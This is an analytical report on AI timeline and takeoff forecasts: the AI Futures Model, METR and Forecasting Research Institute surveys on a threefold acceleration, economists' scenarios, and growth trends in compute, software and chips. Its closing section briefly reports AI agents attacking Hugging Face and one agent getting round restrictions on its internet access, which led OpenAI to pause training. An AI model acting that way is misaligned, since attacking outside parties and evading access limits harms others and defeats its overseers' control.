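Here m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The December medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which give a ratio m/β of 0.79. This ratio works like the returns to research, r, in Forethought's simulation, which has the same threshold of 1 and a median of 1.2. AI Futures Project considers taste a more natural unit than the extra researchers Forethought uses, because it expects taste to drive any software intelligence explosion.

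Successive doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the December simulations. In 17 per cent, each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is faster than in the group's earlier AI 2027 model. If each took exactly 0.7 times as long, the five doublings in the example would take 2.8 years. Takeoff can be fast even without a taste-only singularity, because the company's supply of chips keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

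How fast AI's taste improves affects takeoff more than any other input. In April, Kokotajlo set this input at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland based his estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. He raised the estimate to 2.3 in August because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, according to preliminary results. The evaluation uses tasks with verifiable answers, so it is weaker evidence about choices whose value takes years to become clear.

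The August version also added the time needed to retrain AI with each improved algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The modellers had overlooked this delay, and Brendan Halstead, one of the three authors, suspects there are others like it.

Takeoff tends to be faster in simulations where the Automated Coder arrives early. If automating coding takes little effective compute, reaching the later milestones probably takes little more. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a late Automated Coder would appear in a world with far more chips, which might make the takeoff that follows extremely fast.

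### What the modellers forecast

In the table below, the April results are single runs with every input at its median.

| Date and forecaster | Model's result | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Lifland | Automated Coder in late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Same median, wider spread |
| April 2026, Lifland | November 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | June 2028 | Mid-2028 |
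| August 2026, Halstead | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% |
| November 2026, all authors | | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

Lifland's overall range in December ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th. The range extends much further on the late side because compute and staff grow more slowly in later decades, so each missing step takes longer. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, for the same reason, another year of data might make the forecast less certain if progress was slow. Kokotajlo gave a 6 per cent chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

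The April forecasts moved earlier mainly because of faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The August forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo set his one month earlier than the model's median to account for how closely events were following the AI 2027 scenario.

The largest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say the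 modelling may contain errors, but that these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam's evidence that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work counts most against the time horizon anchor. METR's assessment measures acceleration more directly, but it covers only one company. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also requires AI's taste to match that of the best people within about a year. The forecast moved by a year or more within three months, largely because of one assessment, and could easily move back.

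### Slowdowns, chips and the wider economy

The AI Futures Model forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its authors adopted this condition in August. Before then, they had not made clear whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some authors had assumed the opposite. They decided that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that also depends on guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

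The dates are therefore earlier than a forecast of actual events should be. Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance that the Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date would lower the estimate to 40 per cent. The conditional version is also better suited to studying policy, because the modellers can limit the compute available for AI development and see how much the milestone dates change.

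The largest omission in the other direction is AI's effect on the supply of chips. The model includes growth in compute, but as a fixed projection that was the same in August as in December. It leaves out AI's help with designing chips, building them and expanding the economy that pays for them. These effects take longer than software improvements, though Lifland thinks a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. Mainly for these reasons, in December he raised the probability of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. He raised the probability of a takeoff within one year only from 26 to 30 per cent.

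Halstead makes a similar correction by capping the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each simulation has an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. In a quarter of simulations he also sets a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that must happen in sequence. The caps are guesses, but they have the largest effect on the slowest simulations, in which AI can do all the coding for many years without speeding up chip production.

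## Forecasts conditional on a threefold acceleration

The AI Futures Model's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Other forecasters also use conditional forecasts, to separate two questions that people often combine: how likely AI progress is to speed up by a given amount, and what would happen if it did. For example, two people may both see a 5 per cent chance that AI will transform society by 2030, one because they think an acceleration is unlikely but would have large effects, and the other because they expect an acceleration but think it would change little.

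*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a dispute over the first question. Some observers think AI's growing role in AI research leads towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Most models so far also address the first question, and of the recent ones, only GATE covers the second in much detail.

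METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tracks their accuracy, asked the same people both questions in an August 2025 pilot study. They recruited eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics.

### What counts as threefold

METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months. METR considers this unprecedented, since even the present pace requires growth in investment that may be unsustainable.

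A threefold acceleration would require the annual growth factor to rise far more than threefold. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in all. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, software would have to improve 250-fold a year. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely and expected any rapid gains to come mainly from post-training, the later stages that turn a trained model into a useful one.

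Because of the deadline, the last two-year period that counts runs from January 2027 to December 2028, and progress over that period must average three times the 2018–2024 rate. If progress in 2027 were 1.9 times that rate, progress in 2028 would have to be 4.1 times that rate. An intelligence explosion that began in late 2028 might therefore not meet the condition.

Judging the outcome would also be hard, because someone would have to estimate how much computing power the algorithms of 2018 would have needed to match a 2024 model. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The condition requires growth of about 320-fold a year if the six-year rise was a factor of 10^5, but 3,200-fold if it was 10^7. A panel that made the same mistake about both periods might still compare them correctly. METR saw signs in the written answers that some participants had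 understood the definition differently.

### How likely the forecasters thought it was

| Supposition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | little change | little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | much lower for some |

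The RE-Bench result made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to reach a top score by 2027. One participant added that the tasks don't test novelty or open-ended planning, which matter more for speeding up research. Success at month-long projects had a larger effect on the superforecasters' forecasts, more than doubling their median.

The law of total probability provides a check on these figures. If A is the acceleration and C is the condition, then:

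P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × (1 − P(C))

If a forecaster assigns A a probability of 8 per cent overall and 18 per cent given C, the first term can't exceed 8 per cent, so P(C) is at most 8/18, or 44 per cent. For each group, the table applies the formula to an imaginary forecaster who gives the group's median answers.

| Chance that AI beats people at month-long projects | Superforecaster's chance of acceleration if it doesn't | Expert's chance of acceleration if it doesn't |
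|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 19.9% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 19.7% |
| 75% | impossible | 18.5% |
| 95% | impossible | 10.5% |

The imaginary expert either is almost sure that AI will succeed at month-long projects or thinks success has little bearing on acceleration. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can compete with people on such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. By this calculation, it would do so only if AI succeeds, in which case the gap between the two forecasts of acceleration narrows from 12 percentage points to 2.5. If AI fails, the gap grows to 15 points, because the forecast of a superforecaster who had given success a 25 per cent chance falls to 4.7 per cent while the expert's stays near 20.

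Group medians don't have to obey the law, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. All three of the invented forecasters below are coherent:

| Forecaster | Chance of C | Chance of A given C | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Carla | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| Median | 80% | 18% | 8% |

The eight experts' medians for A match the superforecasters', but their median for C is 80 per cent, far above the 44 per cent limit. The limit therefore can't show that METR's superforecasters contradicted themselves, or how likely they thought the condition was. With so few experts, one or two can also move a median a long way.

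Researchers can test whether forecasters change their minds as they predict they will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory molecular biology. Active Site, which ran the trial, wanted forecasters to record in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. After the forecasters saw the result and one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates narrowed notably, though seeing the other forecasts may have caused some of that agreement.

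### What would follow

METR also asked about four extreme events, chosen as rough signs of explosive growth or instability. They included the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

This gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' had started so low that they hardly changed in absolute terms. Doubling a forecast of 0.4 per cent adds only 0.4 percentage points, while doubling one of 20 per cent adds 20.

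The written answers partly explain the difference. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause these events, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions. Whether six years of progress in two years would be enough to reach AGI depends on how far away AGI is when the acceleration starts.

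The superforecasters have the stronger case on energy. To double consumption in a year, the world would have to add as much energy supply as it already has. Even if the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and energy use kept pace, doubling would take 2.6 years. A forecaster could therefore give this event a low probability and still expect the fastest economic growth in history, so the answers are a poor guide to whether superforecasters expect AI to transform society. The argument from physical limits is much weaker for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which could happen without any new energy supply.

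### AGI, if it comes this century

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

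The year 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. A forecaster with the median expert's answers would put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is half of that, or 40 per cent. The overall chance is 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, and it passes 50 per cent in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is therefore about seven years too early. The gap would be much larger for a sceptic who gave agreement before 2100 only a 55 per cent chance, because the overall chance would reach 50 per cent only near the end of the century.

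The definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for when most panellists will agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it does. This kind of question is easy to misreport. The institute revised both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it had described an earlier question about panellists' judgements.

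Davidson's prior, which ignores what AI can now do, gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100. To move from 20 to 80 per cent, a forecaster needs evidence that is 16 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it does not. The comparison is rough because the two definitions of AGI differ.

### The economy in three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of condition, a description of what AI can do in 2030. Its survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

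In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios require AI to be able to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not firms have adopted it.

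| Economists' forecast for the United States | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
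| AI's share of electricity use, 2050 | 5% | 8.3% | 15% | 8% |

Every row except the first shows medians. The growth forecasts happen to pass the same kind of check as before. Weighting the three scenarios' forecasts of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent by the scenarios' probabilities gives an average of 2.47 per cent, almost exactly the 2.5 per cent that economists forecast without assuming a scenario.

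For 2045–2049, the median economist forecasts growth of 3.5 per cent a year if progress is rapid, and the AI specialists forecast 5.3 per cent. Both figures are far below the growth rates in GATE. Economists expect so little growth mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mention trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

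These delays are well documented, but the comparison is weakest for the rapid scenario. Factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of electric motors, whereas the scenario's robots can work in any existing factory and cost no more than a worker. For growth to be only 3.5 per cent, obstacles would have to last 15 to 20 years after the technology is ready. Many respondents may have imagined a milder scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from the scenario usually assumed that robotics would lag behind cognitive work. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates. The economists are far from certain, and their median 80 per cent interval for growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1 to 7 per cent.

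Survey data from Karger and colleagues suggest that economists disagree mostly about AI's effects on the economy, not about how fast AI will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly disagree about the speed of improvement. For growth to 2030, differing views of what each scenario would do to the economy account for 16.1 per cent of the total variance in the forecasts, compared with 0.3 per cent for disagreement about which scenario will happen. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

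The 0.3 per cent is so small partly because these economists expect similar growth across the scenarios. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 20 per cent or more. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in their forecasts, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent raises expected growth by 0.13 points. For someone who expected 30 per cent growth in the rapid scenario, the same change would add 3.7 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about a wider debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these economists.

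### Capabilities, growth rates and policies

A forecast conditional on a threefold acceleration doesn't specify what AI will be able to do, while one conditional on a capability, such as success at month-long projects, doesn't specify how quickly people will use it. The participants in METR's pilot made different assumptions about the missing information, so their forecasts differed even where they might have agreed about AI's effects. A condition that specified both would be clearer but less likely to be met, which would make the forecast harder to check.

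Both kinds of forecast estimate what to expect on learning that a condition is true. This can differ from what would happen if somebody made the condition true, so neither forecast is a causal claim. Suppose a superforecaster learns that AI has beaten people at month-long research by 2027. This is partly evidence that AI has recently improved very fast, and so that a threefold acceleration may already be under way. That evidence alone should raise the superforecaster's probability of acceleration, even if no company is allowed to use the AI for research.

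The same caution applies to the economic scenarios. Economists forecast that 55.0 per cent of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 59.2 per cent if it is slow. Karger and colleagues convert this difference of 4.2 percentage points into about ten million jobs lost to AI. They acknowledge that the rapid and slow scenarios probably differ in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect. A war over Taiwan, for example, could both slow AI progress by cutting off the supply of chips and reduce employment.

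The difference between the two kinds of forecast matters most for policies, because a government wants to know what its decision will cause. A government would probably introduce a large retraining programme after many people had lost their jobs, so labour force participation could be low in the years with a programme even if the programme helped. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy and estimate only its effect. Economists expected retraining support of up to $25,000 a year per displaced worker to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point. They expected an increase of one percentage point in the rapid scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

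These are still opinions about causes, but experiments can measure some effects directly, at least on a small scale. In a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results too large to be chance would come from the models. Researchers cannot assign a threefold acceleration to half the world, so forecasts of its social effects will still depend on judgement.

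### What has happened to the conditions since

AI now generally beats people at optimisation problems that take about a day, so it has come close to meeting the day-long condition, from which the forecasters expected to learn little. It is much further from meeting the month-long condition. OpenAI estimates that its agents still need help with most research tasks that take four to eight hours. In METR's tests in May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.7 doublings longer. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in about the middle of 2028, but only tidy software tasks rather than open-ended research.

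The evidence for acceleration is stronger, but the measured acceleration is less than threefold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) compares straight trends with trends that bend once and trends that keep accelerating. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. METR's time horizons have doubled a little more than twice as fast since 2024 as they did before.

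The 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is relative to the company's own earlier rate, whereas METR's pilot set the threshold relative to 2018–2024. If Anthropic's earlier rate was already 1.6 times the average for those years, its current rate is about three times that average. That rate would still have to last two years to meet the threshold. A rise in one company's benchmark scores is also weaker evidence than a rise in effective compute across the field.

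Growth from chips has been steady, as the forecasters expected. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year. A threefold acceleration would therefore have to come mostly from software. The superforecasters gave their 8 per cent before this evidence was available, and with the last eligible period about to begin, it looks too low. The experts' 20 per cent is easier to defend, because the condition requires two full years at a pace that even Anthropic may not have reached.

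Forecasts of AI progress have risen more than forecasts of its economic effects. In February 2026, the institute's panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had in the preceding months, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. The panel has tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

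## The variables a thirty-year model needs

A model's forecast depends only on the variables in its equations, whereas someone answering a survey question about 2050 can allow for wars, power shortages and changes of government without listing them. None of the models described so far contains every variable that could matter by the 2050s, and those with the most detail on AI research leave out the economy that has to fund it.

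### What each model contains

In the table below, "set" means the modeller supplies the variable's future path, and "calculated" means the model's equations produce it. A dash means the model has no such variable. The last column is Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought.

| Variable | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | Kwa | AI Futures Model | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
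| Training compute | set | calculated | calculated | set | set | fixed |
| Experiment compute | – | calculated | – | set | set | fixed |
| Researchers | – | set | research budget instead | set | set | AI only |
| Software efficiency | set | calculated | calculated | calculated | calculated | calculated |
| From capability to automation | one threshold | interpolated, 20% to 100% | straight line, 10% to 100% | S-curve that stays below 100% | coding first, then research taste | begins at 100% |
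| Returns to research | – | constant | fall near a ceiling | constant | constant, plus research taste | fall to zero at a limit |
| Data | part of the horizon length | – | – | – | keep pace with algorithms | – |
| Chip production | falling price only | calculated | calculated | set | set | fixed |
| Wider economy | GDP set | calculated | calculated | – | – | – |
| Limits | prices, algorithms, spending | training's share of chips | software | slower growth of inputs after 2029 | slower growth of inputs; limits of intelligence | software |
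| Policy | – | – | – | – | assumes no slowdown | – |

A five-year forecast can reasonably use a path of chip production set in advance. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so AI can do little to change the number of chips in 2028. The number in 2050 will depend on how much AI has changed the economy by then, so a thirty-year model has to calculate chip production within the model.

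Cunningham and colleagues have sketched a model that links research, data, chips and the economy. Including the economy adds five elasticities to their test for self-sustaining acceleration. One of the most important is the effect of AI capability on economic output, and there is little direct evidence on it. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The same feedback loop can run inside one company, which spends its revenue on more chips, without any visible effect on GDP. A ten-year model may therefore need to include only company revenue instead of the whole economy. But over thirty years, AI companies could grow only as fast as the economy once they made up a large part of it.

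### Current growth rates

| Input | Recent growth | Source | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x) | Epoch AI | The compute used for many models since 2024 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3x a year since 2022 | Epoch AI | How each company divides its chips between research and customers |
| Capacity added each quarter | 2.5x a year since 2024 | Epoch AI | |
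| Capacity of the largest data centre | doubles every 7 months, or 3.3x a year | Epoch AI | |
| Staff of leading laboratories | 2x to 3x a year | Cunningham and colleagues | How many of them do research |
| Software efficiency | 3x to 10x a year | Cunningham and colleagues | The companies' own measurements |
| Compute for running AI researchers | no series | | Both its level and its growth |
| Spending on training data | almost no estimates | | Both its level and its growth |

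The two figures for chips are compatible. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have since grown 2.5x a year. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too, so 2.5x is a better starting point for a forecast than 3.3x. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

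The growth rate of computing capacity also depends on how one measures it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its hardware research, the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips rose 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A model that counts AIs working as researchers should use a measure of capacity to run agents, whereas arithmetic capacity is better suited to modeling training.

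Estimates for single companies are much rougher. OpenAI has disclosed its data centres' total power capacity, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google DeepMind has published nothing comparable, and Epoch AI estimates it might have had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even where spending figures exist, as for Anthropic, Epoch AI can't separate staff costs from the rest.

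### Why estimates of software progress differ

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for several quantities. The usual estimate of 3x a year covers pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5x and 10x, the second from Epoch AI's Anson Ho. Progress is hard to measure partly because companies stopped publishing the training compute of most leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of a recent gain came from software.

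Training scale explains another part of the spread. The usual estimate implies that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time and could account for a gain of less than 10x. They estimate that innovations they did not test add less than another 10x. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100x, or about 1.5x a year. Much of the rest of the 22,000x gain appears only in larger training runs. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a separate study by Gundlach, holds data and model size fixed and finds a similar gain of 1.6x a year.

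At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16x to 60x a year. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and it includes the later stages of training. The estimate is useful for forecasting how quickly a capability will spread to smaller developers. It probably overstates how quickly the leaders advance, because a developer catching up may have help that the leader lacked, such as text written by the leader's model.

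Several other estimates fall between 3x and 4x, including three in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One is for training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the falling price of using open models. Because the three are for different quantities, they don't confirm each other.

The right estimate of software growth depends on how the model treats chips. If chips and software both grow, as they do at leading companies now, 3x to 10x a year is a fair range. If the model holds chips fixed, the small-scale figure of about 1.5x may be closer. The choice matters more in longer forecasts because the difference compounds. Software growing 10x a year improves about 400 times as much over five years as software growing 3x a year, and about 170,000 times as much over ten.

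### Inputs that cannot keep growing

The table shows how much an input grows in total at four annual rates. The two lowest rates are the ends of Kwa's range for compute growth after 2029.

| Annual growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 3x | 9x | 800x |
| 2x | 32x | 1,000x | 1 billion x |
| 2.5x | 98x | 9,500x | 900 billion x |
| 3.3x | 390x | 150,000x | 4 million billion x |

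A quantity that grows 2x a year ends up about ten times larger after five years than one that grows 1.25x a year, and more than a million times larger after thirty. The five-year difference is no larger than the uncertainty in many other inputs, but a thirty-year forecast depends mainly on how long fast growth lasts.

Growth in the largest training runs will have to slow even if growth in chip production doesn't. Training compute has grown 5x a year and new chip capacity 2.5x, so the largest run's share of the world's AI chips roughly doubles each year. At that rate, even if the share starts at 0.1 per cent, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world within ten years.

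Electricity supply limits how many chips can run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems rose 2.5x a year while their hardware cost rose 1.9x and their power needs doubled. Performance per watt therefore improved about 1.25x a year, and computing power could grow only that fast if companies could get no more electricity. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If AI uses 30 gigawatts now and its demand doubles every year, in seven years it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates, an average of around 3,500 gigawatts.

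Capital would run out at about the same time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. If that spending then grew 1.9x a year, it would pass a tenth of present world output in under four years and all of it in a little over seven.

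Capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed what their operations brought in by late 2026, but they can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's researchers also estimate that demand for AI output is growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to serve it is growing 3x to 4x. Finance is therefore a minor uncertainty in a forecast for 2028 but a major one by 2040.

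Staff numbers have the most obvious ceiling. A company with 5,000 employees that doubled in size every year would employ everyone on Earth within 21 years. Software probably has a ceiling too, though nobody knows where it is. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software could improve by a further 11 orders of magnitude after AI automates its own research. That improvement would take 23 years at 3x a year, or 11 years at 10x.

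*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year, or ten billion times in a decade. It gets this by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms. The report calculates that if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI task would still fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If ideas get harder to find and research budgets stop growing, software progress should slow too.

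### When a trend breaks

Kwa's model for METR and the AI Futures Model each use a single projection of compute in all their simulations, so the spread of their results doesn't reflect uncertainty about when compute growth will slow. A thirty-year model needs a probability distribution for that date.

AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has can supply one. Suppose we are equally likely to be looking at a trend at any point in its life. There is then an even chance that we are in the first half, with more of the trend ahead of us than behind. More generally, if a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is:

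a / (a + t)

| Trend | Age in years | Lasts 5 more | Lasts 10 more | Lasts 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar rises about 1.5x a year | 60 | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| Training compute rises 4x to 5x a year | 16 | 76% | 62% | 35% |
| METR's time horizon grows exponentially | 7 | 58% | 41% | 19% |
| New chip capacity rises 2.5x a year | 3 | 38% | 23% | 9% |

To use this in a Monte Carlo simulation, a modeller draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and ends the trend after a × (1 − u)/u more years, where a is the trend's current age in years. For a trend that is 16 years old, a draw of 0.8 gives 4 more years, 0.5 gives 16 and 0.2 gives 64.

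Besides Davidson's objection that it is Laplace's rule in another form, the rule has the serious weakness that a trend becomes less likely to break the longer it lasts. The chance of a break in the next year is 6 per cent for a trend that has lasted 16 years and 2.4 per cent for one that has lasted 40. That may suit a gradual improvement such as cheaper computation, but growth in investment becomes harder to sustain as the sums get larger. The 35 per cent chance that training compute will grow 4x to 5x a year for another thirty years is absurd, since it would multiply compute by at least a billion billion. A sensible model would end each trend at the random date or when it reaches a limit on power or money, whichever comes first.

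A modeller also has to specify the growth rate after the break. If compute grows 2.5x a year before the break and 1.25x a year afterwards, each year the break is delayed doubles the final total. Over thirty years, compute grows about 6,500-fold if the break comes after three years and 800,000-fold if it comes after ten. Growth can also speed up at a break, as it did for the time horizon in 2024.

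These probabilities are only a starting point, because the rule is a guess rather than an estimate from a collection of past trends. Counting such breaks across many technologies would improve it and take fairly little work.

### Inputs that move together

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists what could end the present boom: a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. Most of these would affect several inputs at once. If lenders lost confidence, companies would buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments and hire fewer researchers. A simulation that draws the three growth rates independently would rarely have them all low or all high together, so it would understate the chances of both a long stagnation and a long boom.

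Over thirty years, the correlation between compute growth and software progress has a large effect on the uncertainty in effective compute. Suppose a modeller's uncertainty about the total growth of each is a factor of 1,000 in either direction. If the two are independent, the uncertainty in effective compute is a factor of about 17,000 in either direction. If they always rise and fall together, it is a factor of a million.

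Some inputs should be negatively correlated. Researchers usually estimate software progress as the part of the capability gain that growth in compute doesn't explain, so a higher estimate for compute means a lower one for software. If effective compute has grown 12x a year, compute and software might have grown 4x and 3x, or 3x and 4x. Drawing each independently from a range of 3x to 4x would sometimes give combined growth of about 9x or 16x, which doesn't match the observed 12x. A model needs both this correlation, which applies to errors in measuring past growth, and the shared effect of a boom or slump on future growth.

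Investment drives growth in chips, staff and experiments, so the simplest method is to sample the state of investment first for each simulated decade, then sample growth in all three from ranges that depend on it.

### Policy as a variable

Deliberate slowdowns by AI companies stopped being hypothetical in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 17 November, however, Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Our latest work*.

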